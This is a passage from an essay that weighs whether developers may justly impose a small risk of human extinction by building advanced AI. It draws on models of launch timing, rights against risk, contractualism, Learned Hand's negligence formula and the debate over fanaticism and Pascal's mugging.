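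Growiec and Prettner estimate that, with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of extinction when AI takes over. Like their inputs for LeCun, that 10 percent is conditional on a takeover, so someone who thinks a takeover is 10 percent likely would put the overall chance of extinction from one at 1 percent. The sacrifice is also less drastic than it sounds, because when consumption grows at 30 percent a year, permanently losing 87.5 percent of it means reaching each level of consumption about seven years late.

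Using a single planner hides disagreements between people. Jones points out that the poor gain more from extra consumption, so they have more reason to gamble than the rich. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few company heads or politicians with an unusual tolerance for risk will make the choice for everyone. If so, a developer who considers only her own tolerance for risk will probably set the threshold for acceptable risk too high.

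### Knowledge and protection from other dangers

These models leave out things that some people want from AI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He had said it might be as high as 2 percent, which some readers mistook for his estimate of the danger. He separately estimated a probability of about 2 percent that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction.

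Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, concluded that research should proceed "with extreme caution". He thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it. He also doubted that a system intelligent enough to master moral philosophy would pursue a foolish goal without ever questioning it, and thought AI might well remain a set of tools that cannot plot against anyone. These are reasons to think the danger is small, but they don't show that answers to great questions are worth a 2 percent risk of extinction. That is a judgment about how much the answers matter, and a person with little interest in mathematics or cosmology could reasonably set her own Faust parameter, the risk she would accept to learn them, near zero.

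Aaronson has since become more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of the same name, he remains less confident of disaster than they are. But he is now convinced that governments need to be more cautious about AI, and he regrets not reaching this view sooner. He does not revise his Faust parameter in the post, and he would not need to, because he can think disaster more likely without changing how much risk he would accept.

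Protection from other catastrophes is easier to compare with the risk from AI, because both change the chance of the same kind of loss. Someone who accepts Ord's 3 percent estimate for engineered pandemics and puts the risk from AI at 1 percent would break even if AI removed a third of the pandemic risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that humanity could quite easily be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI could make the other dangers worse, for example by designing pathogens. Any estimate of AI's protective benefit therefore has to subtract the help it gives to attackers.

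### The cost of delay

Bostrom's paper deals most directly with waiting. He considers only the interests of people now alive, whom he takes to have 40 years left on average. If AI goes well, he supposes, everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately with a probability *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

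(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or if *x* is below 97 percent. If success adds only 20 years, the threshold is 33 percent. Neither figure is a recommendation, and Bostrom notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left.

He then allows the launch to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress, including these:

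| Yearly reduction in the risk | Starting risk 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no delay | no delay | 8 months |
| 50% | no delay | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| 90% | no delay | 8 months | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 1.7 months | 6 months | 9.5 months |

In the first column, a developer with a credence of 1 percent should launch at once unless safety research is extremely fast. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying in each year before the launch, so waiting is worthwhile only while it reduces the probability of catastrophe by about 2.4 percentage points a year. A risk of 1 percent can fall by at most 1 percentage point in total.

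But this overstates how many people would die during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 1 in 130 of everyone alive. That is well below the 1 in 40 that an average of 40 remaining years might suggest, because most people alive are not old. If the actual death rate replaces Bostrom's, a developer who starts with a 1 percent risk and expects research to remove 90 percent of it in a year should wait about six months, whereas in Bostrom's table she should not wait at all.

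Bostrom favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from the actual system. He also models a developer who can test the system but does not know how dangerous it is. She begins with equal credence in risks from 1 to 99 percent, so she is far more worried than a sceptic. But even when the true risk is 1 percent, her average delay is between four and nineteen months in seven of his eight scenarios, so in this model testing can be worth a delay even when the system turns out to be fairly safe.

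Models of delay are sensitive to details. Houlden extended Jones's model to include pauses, in *‘The AI Dilemma’*. A 2025 update to the post reported a coding error and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases after all. Waiting can also carry risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) recommends an extra month of research only if it reduces the danger of later development by more than the danger the laboratory runs while it continues learning. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could shift the work to less scrupulous developers, or lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends.

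The mathematician Olle Haggstrom makes the most forceful reply to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!*. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, ignores what living people actually want, and never mentions their consent. Bostrom leaves out future generations deliberately, but doing so makes a great difference. In 2003 he argued that, if future people count, lowering the risk of extinction could be worth even a very long delay. So his new results cannot justify haste to anyone who gives future people much weight.

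Haggstrom predicts that most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life that carried even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse. He has no survey to support this, and many patients accept a 1 percent chance of dying in an operation for a much smaller benefit. But those patients risk only their own lives, and they may care about the survival of their children or of humanity in a way that adding up individual life expectancies does not capture.

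Another critic feared that people would cite the paper to support speeding up AI and forget its assumptions. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not defend its restriction to existing people as the correct view, but that it might form part of a better one. That is a fair defence of the research, but it means that a developer who relies on the paper to justify launching has to defend the restriction herself.

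### What someone at 1 percent must believe

If the only alternative is never to build advanced AI, a person with a 1 percent credence in extinction can justify building it without expecting extraordinary benefits. On Bostrom's assumptions, the gamble breaks even if success adds about five months to average life expectancy. In Jones's second model, it breaks even if AI permanently raises growth from 2 percent to 2.6 percent a year when γ is 2, or to 3.9 percent when γ is 3. Cutting the death rate by about 2 percent would also be enough, without any extra growth. The 1 percent must cover the whole project, including every later release, and the benefits must be ones that a safer kind of AI could not provide, which excludes any cures that narrower systems could also find.

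A developer can usually build the same system later, after more work on safety. Delay postpones the benefits, and only people who die in the meantime miss them entirely. The next table treats each credence as the risk from launching now and compares the expected deaths with 170,000 deaths for each day of delay.

| Credence | Longest delay worth accepting to remove the whole risk | Share of the risk that a month's delay must remove |
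|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 months | 6% |
| 0.38% | 6 months | 17% |
| 0.01% | 5 days | cannot break even |

At a 1 percent risk of extinction, launching today is justified only if another month of work would remove less than about 6 percent of that risk. At 0.01 percent, a month's delay would cause more deaths than it could prevent, although work that does not delay the launch could still be worthwhile.

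These figures assume that AI will eventually prevent every death, including those from accidents and extreme old age, which strengthens the case for haste. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, delay would lead to a tenth as many deaths, and a month's delay would be worthwhile at a 1 percent risk of extinction if it removed about 0.6 percent of that risk. Delay also postpones economic growth, but this matters less. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, waiting a year for faster growth is about as bad as a 0.2 percent risk of extinction. The figures leave out future generations, who would lose far more from extinction than from a month's delay. They also assume that no competitor launches an equally dangerous system while the developer waits.

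Whether a month's delay can remove 6 percent of the risk depends partly on why a developer puts the risk at 1 percent. Suppose she thinks there is a 1-in-50 chance that her system has a dangerous flaw, and that if it does, launching it is 50 percent likely to kill everyone. Her credence in catastrophe is then 1 percent. If a month of testing would reliably reveal the flaw, it could remove nearly all of the risk, about sixteen times the reduction needed to justify the delay. Another developer might also put the risk at 1 percent because she thinks any system of this kind could fail in a way that no available test would detect. A month of testing would remove almost none of that risk, so she would need some other reason to wait.

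## Whether imposing a small risk wrongs the people exposed to it

A developer who skips a month of worthwhile testing has chosen badly, and she may also have wronged the people her system might kill. Cost-benefit calculations add up gains and losses without regard to whose they are, so they don't settle whether she owes those people the testing.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) uses a taxi ride to examine this question. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge starts to lift for a ship. Any sensible passenger would decline the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

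Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Both men hope to do something useful for other people, and both have to weigh that benefit against a possible disaster that would do far more harm than the benefit would do good. Both would die in the disaster, which gives them a reason to be careful but doesn't protect anyone else.

Häggström also lists three differences between the taxi ride and an AI release, all of which he thinks make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. We know the odds in the taxi, whereas nobody has a reliable probability for an AI release. The possible benefits and harms of AI are both vastly larger. And the driver asks his passengers, while Altman asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

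The passenger's stakes may not be comparable to those of AI. If she has 40 years to live, a 1 percent chance of death takes nearly five months from her expected life, about 42,000 times the five minutes she would save. Even a 0.01 percent chance would take 35 hours. She would lose far more than she gained at any of the sceptic's credences, so we can object to the risk without claiming that it wrongs anyone. AI, by contrast, might offer people far more than five months of extra life.

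Suppose instead that a successful jump would add ten years to each passenger's life, making the gamble a good one for everyone in the car. A driver who accelerates without asking still seems to wrong his passengers, because they were entitled to decide whether to risk their lives. If that is right, a developer can owe people something even when the expected benefits of building AI outweigh the expected harms.

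### A right not to be put at risk

The simplest explanation of how imposing a risk could wrong someone is that people have a right not to be endangered. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, holds that everyone has this right *prima facie*, meaning unless something overrides it. Other considerations must often override it, because a strict right would forbid you to drive in any town where other people live.

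In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker defends building advanced AI by arguing that risking other people's deaths cannot be enough to make an action wrong, since commuters may run someone over and people with flu may infect whoever they talk to. Decker adds that anyone who argues about the size of the risk has already accepted consequentialism, the view that only results matter.

The first point is correct, but the second doesn't follow, because a person can care about both the size of a risk and who bears it. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will face a 90 percent chance of death, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, while releasing the gas means ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to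 send him, because it would be unfair to expose one man to so much danger.

Hansson tries out several rules for when the right not to be put at risk can be overridden. If a risk only has to bring greater benefits to somebody, one person can be sacrificed for another's profit. If every risky act has to benefit each person it endangers, driving is forbidden, since a stranger's trip across town does nothing for me. But I do benefit from a practice that lets us both drive. People can also exchange different risks, as when I live beside the factory that makes your medicine and you live beside the one that makes my paint. Hansson adds a fairness condition because such a system could leave workers in dangerous jobs barely better off than they would be outside society while other people take most of the gains. He concludes that a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking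 that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

AI development does not clearly meet this condition. The danger of extinction falls on everyone, so nobody is in the repairman's position. But a nurse does not impose any comparable danger on the staff of an AI company in return. She therefore needs a fair share of AI's benefits in exchange for the risk, and she may not receive one if the wealth goes mainly to shareholders.

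The kind of benefit may matter too. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, thinks that risking great harm to people without their consent is especially hard to justify when the aim is a "pure benefit", one that relieves nothing bad. He argues that we may drive a little less carefully than usual to get a badly injured person to hospital, but not to make someone's pleasure more intense. On this view, a cure for cancer could justify more risk than better entertainment could.

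Some defenders of a right against risk would let people impose risks if they compensate those whose rights they infringe. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with this proposal, and with the alternative of setting a threshold below which a risk violates no right. Nobody would be left to pay or be paid after extinction, so an AI developer would have to compensate people in advance, for example by sharing profits with everyone while the risk lasts.

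### How large the risk is to one person

Whatever the right theory is, a larger risk should be harder to justify. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed limits of concern for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He describes these as the levels people accept, which may differ from the levels they ought to accept.

As another comparison, Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that an average American has about a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in a car accident each year. The table shows each credence as a risk to one person who would otherwise live to 2100. Unless the danger comes soon, older people would face less risk because they would be exposed for less time.

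| Credence | Total risk | Yearly risk if spread evenly to 2100 | Yearly risk if it all falls in one decade | Total as a multiple of a 1-in-100,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 7,400 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.38% | 1 in 263 | 1 in 19,500 | 1 in 2,600 | 380 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 740,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

A developer whose credence in AI catastrophe is 0.01 percent can plausibly say that she exposes each person to no more risk than people routinely impose on one another, since this adds about as much danger over a lifetime as one year of American traffic. At 1 percent, she cannot say so if the danger falls within a decade, because each person's yearly risk would be ten times the risk from cars. Both credences exceed the usual limits for lethal risks. Those limits also concern hazards that kill a few people among many, and a person's individual risk is the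 same whether she would die alone or with everybody else.

### Risking as a wrong in itself

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that imposing a risk can set back a person's interest in autonomy even if no injury or fear results. He compares it to hiding a trap on a path. Walking there is no longer an acceptable option for me, even if I never go that way or learn about the trap. A drunk driver likewise narrows the safe options of everyone nearby. On this account, a developer could be wronging people now by building an AI system that will turn out to be harmless.

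In a Jotwell review (2018), Kenneth Simons raises several doubts about the fuller version of this account in Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk*. He suggests that a trap is a persuasive example partly because a trapper means to restrict someone's movements, which a careless driver does not. Simons also imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, and nothing the patient does affects the likelihood. The patient is in grave danger, yet no particular choice of hers has become less safe. Sebok, also writing in Jotwell, objects that risk "limits" a person's options only in a metaphorical sense.

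The risk of extinction from AI resembles the sponge more than the trap. Most people can do nothing to avoid it, and staying at home is no safer than going out. Their reason to object is the greater chance of dying, so the wrong done to them should shrink as that chance shrinks. Oberdiek accepts in a note that some risks are too remote to affect autonomy, such as a trap in a distant forest that a city-dweller never visits. A developer who puts the risk of extinction at 0.01 percent might say the same of her system, though it could kill people wherever they live.

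Oberdiek's account also implies a duty to investigate. As Simons explains it, the relevant risk is the one a reasonable person would recognise after taking proper care to find out the facts, so a developer's conduct is not acceptable just because she sincerely believes the danger is low. Häggström gives the example of the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists had looked into whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and judged it very unlikely, but a later report still called for further work. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but if risking can be wrong in itself, it remains an open question whether the physicists had done enough to find out.

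### Absolute prohibitions and thresholds

Some moral theories forbid killing innocent people whatever the benefits. This prohibition is easy to apply to someone who drops a brick on a pedestrian, but harder to apply to someone who drops a brick from a roof without checking whether anyone is below. An AI developer is like the second person, since she doesn't intend to kill anyone and thinks she probably won't.

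*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) sets out three ways to extend an absolute prohibition, such as one on killing innocent people, to uncertain cases. Prohibiting any action that might kill an innocent person would rule out nearly everything, while prohibiting only actions that are certain to do so would rule out almost nothing. The remaining option is to set a probability threshold, such as 1 percent, above which no benefit can justify the risk.

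Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, show what is wrong with thresholds. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a sniper can save each group only by shooting the skier. Her moral theory tells her to shoot deliberate killers but absolutely forbids her to shoot people who don't know what they are doing. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent and each skier has an independent 0.6 percent chance of being innocent. She may shoot either skier. But the chance that at least one is innocent is

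1 − (1 − 0.006)² ≈ 1.2%,

so she may not shoot both. She could reply that each shot deserves its own assessment. Then she may kill both skiers with two bullets, but not with a single bullet that passes through both, which is hard to believe.

A developer who releases one system after another faces the same problem. If each release carries an independent 0.38 percent risk of extinction, every release falls below a 1 percent threshold, but three together carry a risk of 1.1 percent. At 0.01 percent per release, the total passes 1 percent with the 101st release. Häggström makes this point about Aaronson's 2 percent Faust parameter, arguing that if a 2 percent risk is acceptable for each new model, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after a few dozen releases (35, if the risks are independent). A threshold therefore has to apply to the whole course of development.

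The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a reply by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, who apply the threshold separately to each potential victim. The sniper may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 0.6 percent chance of being wrongly killed. This doesn't help the developer, whose releases endanger the same people every time. Huemer objects that applying the threshold to each person separately favours exposing many people to risks just below it over exposing one person to a risk just above it. With a threshold of 1 percent, a developer could impose a 0.9 percent risk of death on all of humanity for a large enough benefit, but could not impose a 1.1 percent risk on one person.

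The encyclopedia also describes a method that doesn't need a fixed threshold. If the benefits of saving lives have a maximum total value of, say, 100, and killing one innocent person has a value of −1,000, then no number of lives saved can justify a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10 percent. How this applies to AI depends on how wrongs to different people combine. If extinction counted as a single violation, all three of the sceptic's credences would pass the test. If each of 8.2 billion deaths counts separately, the highest permissible risk is about 1 in 82 billion.

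### What each person could reasonably reject

According to contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject on her own behalf. On this view, the strongest individual complaint prevails, and small complaints from many people cannot add up to outweigh it. For example, if we can either save Ann's life or spare any number of people a mild headache, we should save Ann.

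It is less clear what counts as a complaint when nobody knows who will be harmed. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the dispute with an example from Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of these vaccines:

| Vaccine | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and an independent 0.1% chance of dying |
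| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 children, whom we can identify now, die |

Frick defends *ex ante* contractualism, which discounts each person's complaint by the probability that she will suffer the harm. Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 leaves every child with a paralysed leg, while Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for every child, so we can tell each of them that we did what was best for her. Vaccine 3 is unacceptable on this view because it means certain death for identified children, who can complain of that. Under *ex post* contractualism, the strength of a complaint depends on the harm someone will actually suffer. About 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than any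 child with a paralysed leg, so the ex post view favours Vaccine 1.

Rüger thinks Frick's view gives too much weight to whether we can identify the victim. In his counterexample, a villain will either shoot one hostage dead or injure 25 others, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If we can see that the first hostage is Zeta, both kinds of contractualism require us to save her. In a second version, all 26 hostages are hidden in opaque boxes. Each hostage's life then has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain kills one at random and 9.52 if he injures 25, so the ex ante view permits the killing. Rüger sees no reason why opaque boxes should make this difference.

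The dispute matters less for extinction than for vaccines. Vaccine 2's failures are independent, so it is practically certain that some child will die. AI would kill everybody or, if the sceptic is right, probably nobody. An ex post contractualist could treat even an unlikely death as certain, but then she would have to prohibit driving. If she instead discounts the complaint by the probability that anyone will have it, she gets the same figure as Frick, because the probability that AI kills somebody in this way equals the probability that it kills any given person.

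On the scale from the vaccine example, a healthy person's complaint is then worth 0.1 points at a credence of 1 percent, 0.038 at 0.38 percent and 0.001 at 0.01 percent. A paralysed leg counts for two points, 20 times the largest of these. A good enough prospect of benefits could outweigh such small complaints. But if a precaution would remove the risk while burdening everyone even less, anyone could reasonably reject a principle that let the developer skip it.

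Frick's view can also favour haste. Suppose a patient will die this month unless AI arrives in time to cure her, and an immediate launch has a 5 percent chance of saving her. Her complaint against a month of testing is stronger than anyone's complaint against a 1 percent risk, and contractualists don't allow the others to add their complaints together, so she would outweigh everybody else. A contractualist can avoid this by saying that her claim to be rescued is weaker than other people's claim not to be endangered for her sake. That seems right, but it is a further moral premise that doesn't follow from the size of the complaints.

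Other contractualists change how they treat risk. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, which exists in the world and doesn't merely reflect our ignorance. If a finished system either has a fatal flaw or doesn't, a sceptic's 1 percent credence may describe only her own ignorance, and people could have a full-strength complaint if the flaw is there. But she has to decide before she knows whether it is, and a theory that leaves out her evidence is of little help. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, suggests counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under, which at least explains why a person might object to a danger she survives.

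### Whose consent would be enough

The taxi driver could solve his problem by asking for permission, but if a developer needed permission from everyone she might kill, a single refusal would stop her, however small the risk or great the benefits. Häggström accepts that a universal veto would halt most large engineering projects and much of the progress that has made people richer. Hansson adds that people would block one another's activities. If you forbade my car and I forbade your coal fire, for example, we would both be worse off.

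One alternative is to ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk contrasts two answers. John Rawls imagined people choosing a social order without knowing what position they would occupy or how likely each position was, and thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi assumed they would know the probabilities and choose the highest expected utility. Rawls's rule would favour avoiding even a tiny risk of extinction, while Harsanyi's would accept one for large enough gains. We cannot decide which rule to use just by imagining the agreement.

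Decker thinks everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Many probably would, although Häggström has predicted that most people would be appalled by a similar offer. People's attitudes to risk differ, and *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) argues that some people could reasonably reject the thresholds that existing contractualist theories imply. The paper proposes using a population's average attitude to risk. This prevents the most timid person from deciding for everyone, but it exposes all those who are more cautious than average to a danger they would have refused.

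Collective consent might instead come through politics. Häggström thinks this would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he saw neither in August 2025. Even an ideal American election would cover only about 4 percent of the people at risk, so consent for humanity would need something like an international agreement. Children and anyone else without a vote would still depend on others to represent them.

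Demanding a treaty for every product that could conceivably kill someone would be excessive. People already let elected governments and their regulators approve medicines and power stations without a referendum on each. At a 0.01 percent credence in AI catastrophe, similar approval might be enough, since the danger to each person is similar in size to familiar risks. At 1 percent, a developer who relies on a general licence to do business is claiming a permission that hardly anyone knew they were giving.

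### The negligence formula

A duty of care also needs content, since "be careful" doesn't tell a developer which tests to run. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand offered a formula in a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard to look after it. A person is negligent if she fails to take a precaution when

*B* < *PL*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. (Simons's review states the inequality the wrong way round.) For the driver reversing out of her driveway, *B* is two seconds. If a child behind the car would lose 70 years of life, a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting her makes *PL* about two and a half days. The driver is plainly negligent if she doesn't look.

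When a precaution removes only part of a risk, *P* should be the part it removes. Suppose a test costs $1 billion and a court values each life at only $100,000, a small fraction of the usual figures. The loss of 8.2 billion lives comes to $820 trillion. The formula requires the test if it removes more than about 1/8,200 of a 1 percent risk, 1/3,100 of a 0.38 percent risk, or 1/82 of a 0.01 percent risk. *B* includes the cost of any delay, so the formula might not require a long pause even if it requires a short test.

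The formula uses the same arithmetic as the expected-harm argument but adds that someone who skips a required precaution breaches a duty to the people she endangers. Scholars often read it as a utilitarian rule, but Simons, in a Jotwell review, cites work, including his own, that reconciles it with fairness. It can be read as requiring a developer to give the safety of strangers, including people who never use her product, as much weight as her own time and money. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024), a study of AI systems that act with little supervision, likewise treats developers as having moral duties to society as well as to their users.

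Courts usually enforce this duty by making negligent people pay for the damage they cause. No court would exist after an extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer no reason to prevent one. The duty has to guide her beforehand, through her own conscience or regulation. A developer who has publicly put the risk at 1 percent also can't easily plead ignorance. If she then skips an easy precaution, her conduct is closer to recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a serious risk, than to inattention.

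Under Hand's formula, someone who imposes a risk does not need permission from the people exposed to it. She is not negligent once she has taken every precaution whose burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent, even if a risk of 1 percent remains. The driver who could add ten years to his passengers' lives might also satisfy the formula by checking his brakes and measuring the gap before he jumps, but his passengers could still complain that he never asked them.

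## Fanaticism: whether tiny chances of enormous harm should decide

Hand's formula and the expected-harm argument both multiply the probability of a loss by its size. That works well enough for ordinary accidents. But if there is no limit to how large the loss can be, even an absurd story with a tiny probability can seem to justify any sacrifice. A sceptic may suspect that warnings about AI work in the same way.

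Philosophers usually discuss this problem through *Pascal's mugging*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Nick Bostrom wrote up as a dialogue in 2009. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story, in which a man in a dark alley tells Blaise Pascal that he has magical powers and offers him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life for his wallet. Pascal is almost sure that the man is lying. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) has him put the chance that the mugger will deliver at no more than one in 10 quadrillion. At exactly those odds, the expected gain is 100 happy days, which is worth more than most wallets. Pascal could lower his estimate a thousandfold, but the mugger can promise any number of days, so he could respond by offering a million times as many.

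Suppose a mugger writes to the head of an AI company that a demon will torture 10⁴⁰ people in another universe unless she sends him everything the company owns. She can't be certain he is wrong. If she always acts to reduce expected harm, she should pay him, unless a second letter threatens even more victims, in which case she should pay its writer instead. Her money would go to whoever described the most victims, and none would go toward dangers that people have reason to believe in. If the expected-harm argument commits her to this, she has good grounds for rejecting it.

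Accepting such trades without limit is *fanaticism*. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defines it for goods as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* so large that a chance ε of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain. The version for harms is similar. For any probability above zero and any harm we could have for certain, there is some greater harm so bad that even that probability of the greater harm is worse than the certain one.

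### A chain of good trades

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a case in which you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 percent chance of working. You accept, and he offers another trade. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

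| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Refusing any one of these trades seems overcautious, since each offers ten times as much life for a barely noticeable increase in risk. But if you accept 50,000 of them, you will almost certainly die the same night and lose the year you were guaranteed.

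Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem is general. If a large enough increase in a good always makes up for a slight fall in its probability, then we can start with any good we can have for certain and build a chain of prospects, each better than the one before, that ends with a probability as close to zero as we like. If "better than" is *transitive*, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last prospect in the chain is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call accepting this *recklessness*, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. To avoid it, we must either be *timid*, holding that at some point no increase in the good makes up for a slight fall in probability, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

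Someone who denies transitivity might think B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. They would then pay a little for each swap and end up with A again, but with less money. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set aside the option of denying transitivity and compare the other two.

Timidity also has surprising implications. Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. On a timid view, this might be at least as good as a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose the machine is improved so that when it works, it usually saves 10,000 people, but one time in a hundred it saves only 999. This is plainly better. We can repeat the change, each time multiplying the usual number by ten and subtracting one from the number saved in the unlucky case. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving a vast number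 of people and otherwise saves nobody. Every change was an improvement, yet on the timid view the final machine is no better than the original.

Recklessness has its own problems. The *St Petersburg gamble* gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4 units, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. A reckless person would therefore want to swap whatever she won for a new ticket to the same gamble. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, given some weak assumptions, she must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however tiny, to any certain finite reward.

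We can build the same chain from harms. One certain death is less bad than a 99.9 percent chance of ten deaths, which is less bad than a 99.8 percent chance of a hundred. But if only people now alive count, the chain stops after nine steps, at a 99.1 percent chance of a billion deaths, because a tenth step would require 10 billion victims. To reach small probabilities within that limit, the probability has to fall much faster. If each step halves the probability and triples the number of deaths, 20 steps lead from one certain death to a one-in-a-million chance of 3.5 billion deaths. Someone who thinks each step makes things worse must conclude that the one-in-a-million chance is worse than the single death, which hardly seems fanatical.

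### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism, and tests it on a case he calls Dyson's Wager. You can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly use it to prevent one death from malaria, or to one that will fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. There is a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, that your donation to the research will make it possible to create infinitely many blissful lives. The research therefore has the higher expected value. Wilkinson admits that choosing it seems wrong to him intuitively, but he doesn't think that intuition deserves much trust.

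People are bad at judging small probabilities. Wilkinson cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another study, many people thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk at all. In a third, subjects would pay nothing to insure themselves against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. This evidence should worry someone who feels that a 1 percent chance of extinction is too small to bother with. It gives less support to Dyson's Wager, because even if we wrongly neglect 1 percent risks, that doesn't show that we also wrongly neglect 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chances.

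Wilkinson's more distinctive argument is a dilemma. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that for some tiny probability, no number of lives saved with that probability is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. If such a long shot can still be better than saving one person for certain, then our ranking changes when we multiply the number of lives in each option by 1,000, which is odd if each life is worth as much as any other. If it can't, then the long shot can't be better than even a trivial benefit that is certain. In that case, somewhere between the tiny probability and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one. Wilkinson finds both results harder to believe than fanaticism.

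Wilkinson also revives an old argument about ancient Egypt. He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must sometimes let the right choice today depend on how well people lived thousands of years ago, and so would have to study Egyptology before deciding what to do. This seems wrong, since nothing we do now will affect those people.

These arguments are strong against someone who thinks value adds up across lives without limit but still wants to ignore long shots, and weaker against someone who doubts that value adds up this way. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, partly because we live only once and so can't count on our gains and losses averaging out. Wilkinson replies that in moral matters many people make many decisions, and even fanatical gambles turn out well if enough people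 take them. This reply fits extinction poorly, because after one loss nobody is left to take the next gamble. If anything, that is a reason to be more careful about extinction than maximizing expected value would require.

### Putting a limit on how bad things can get

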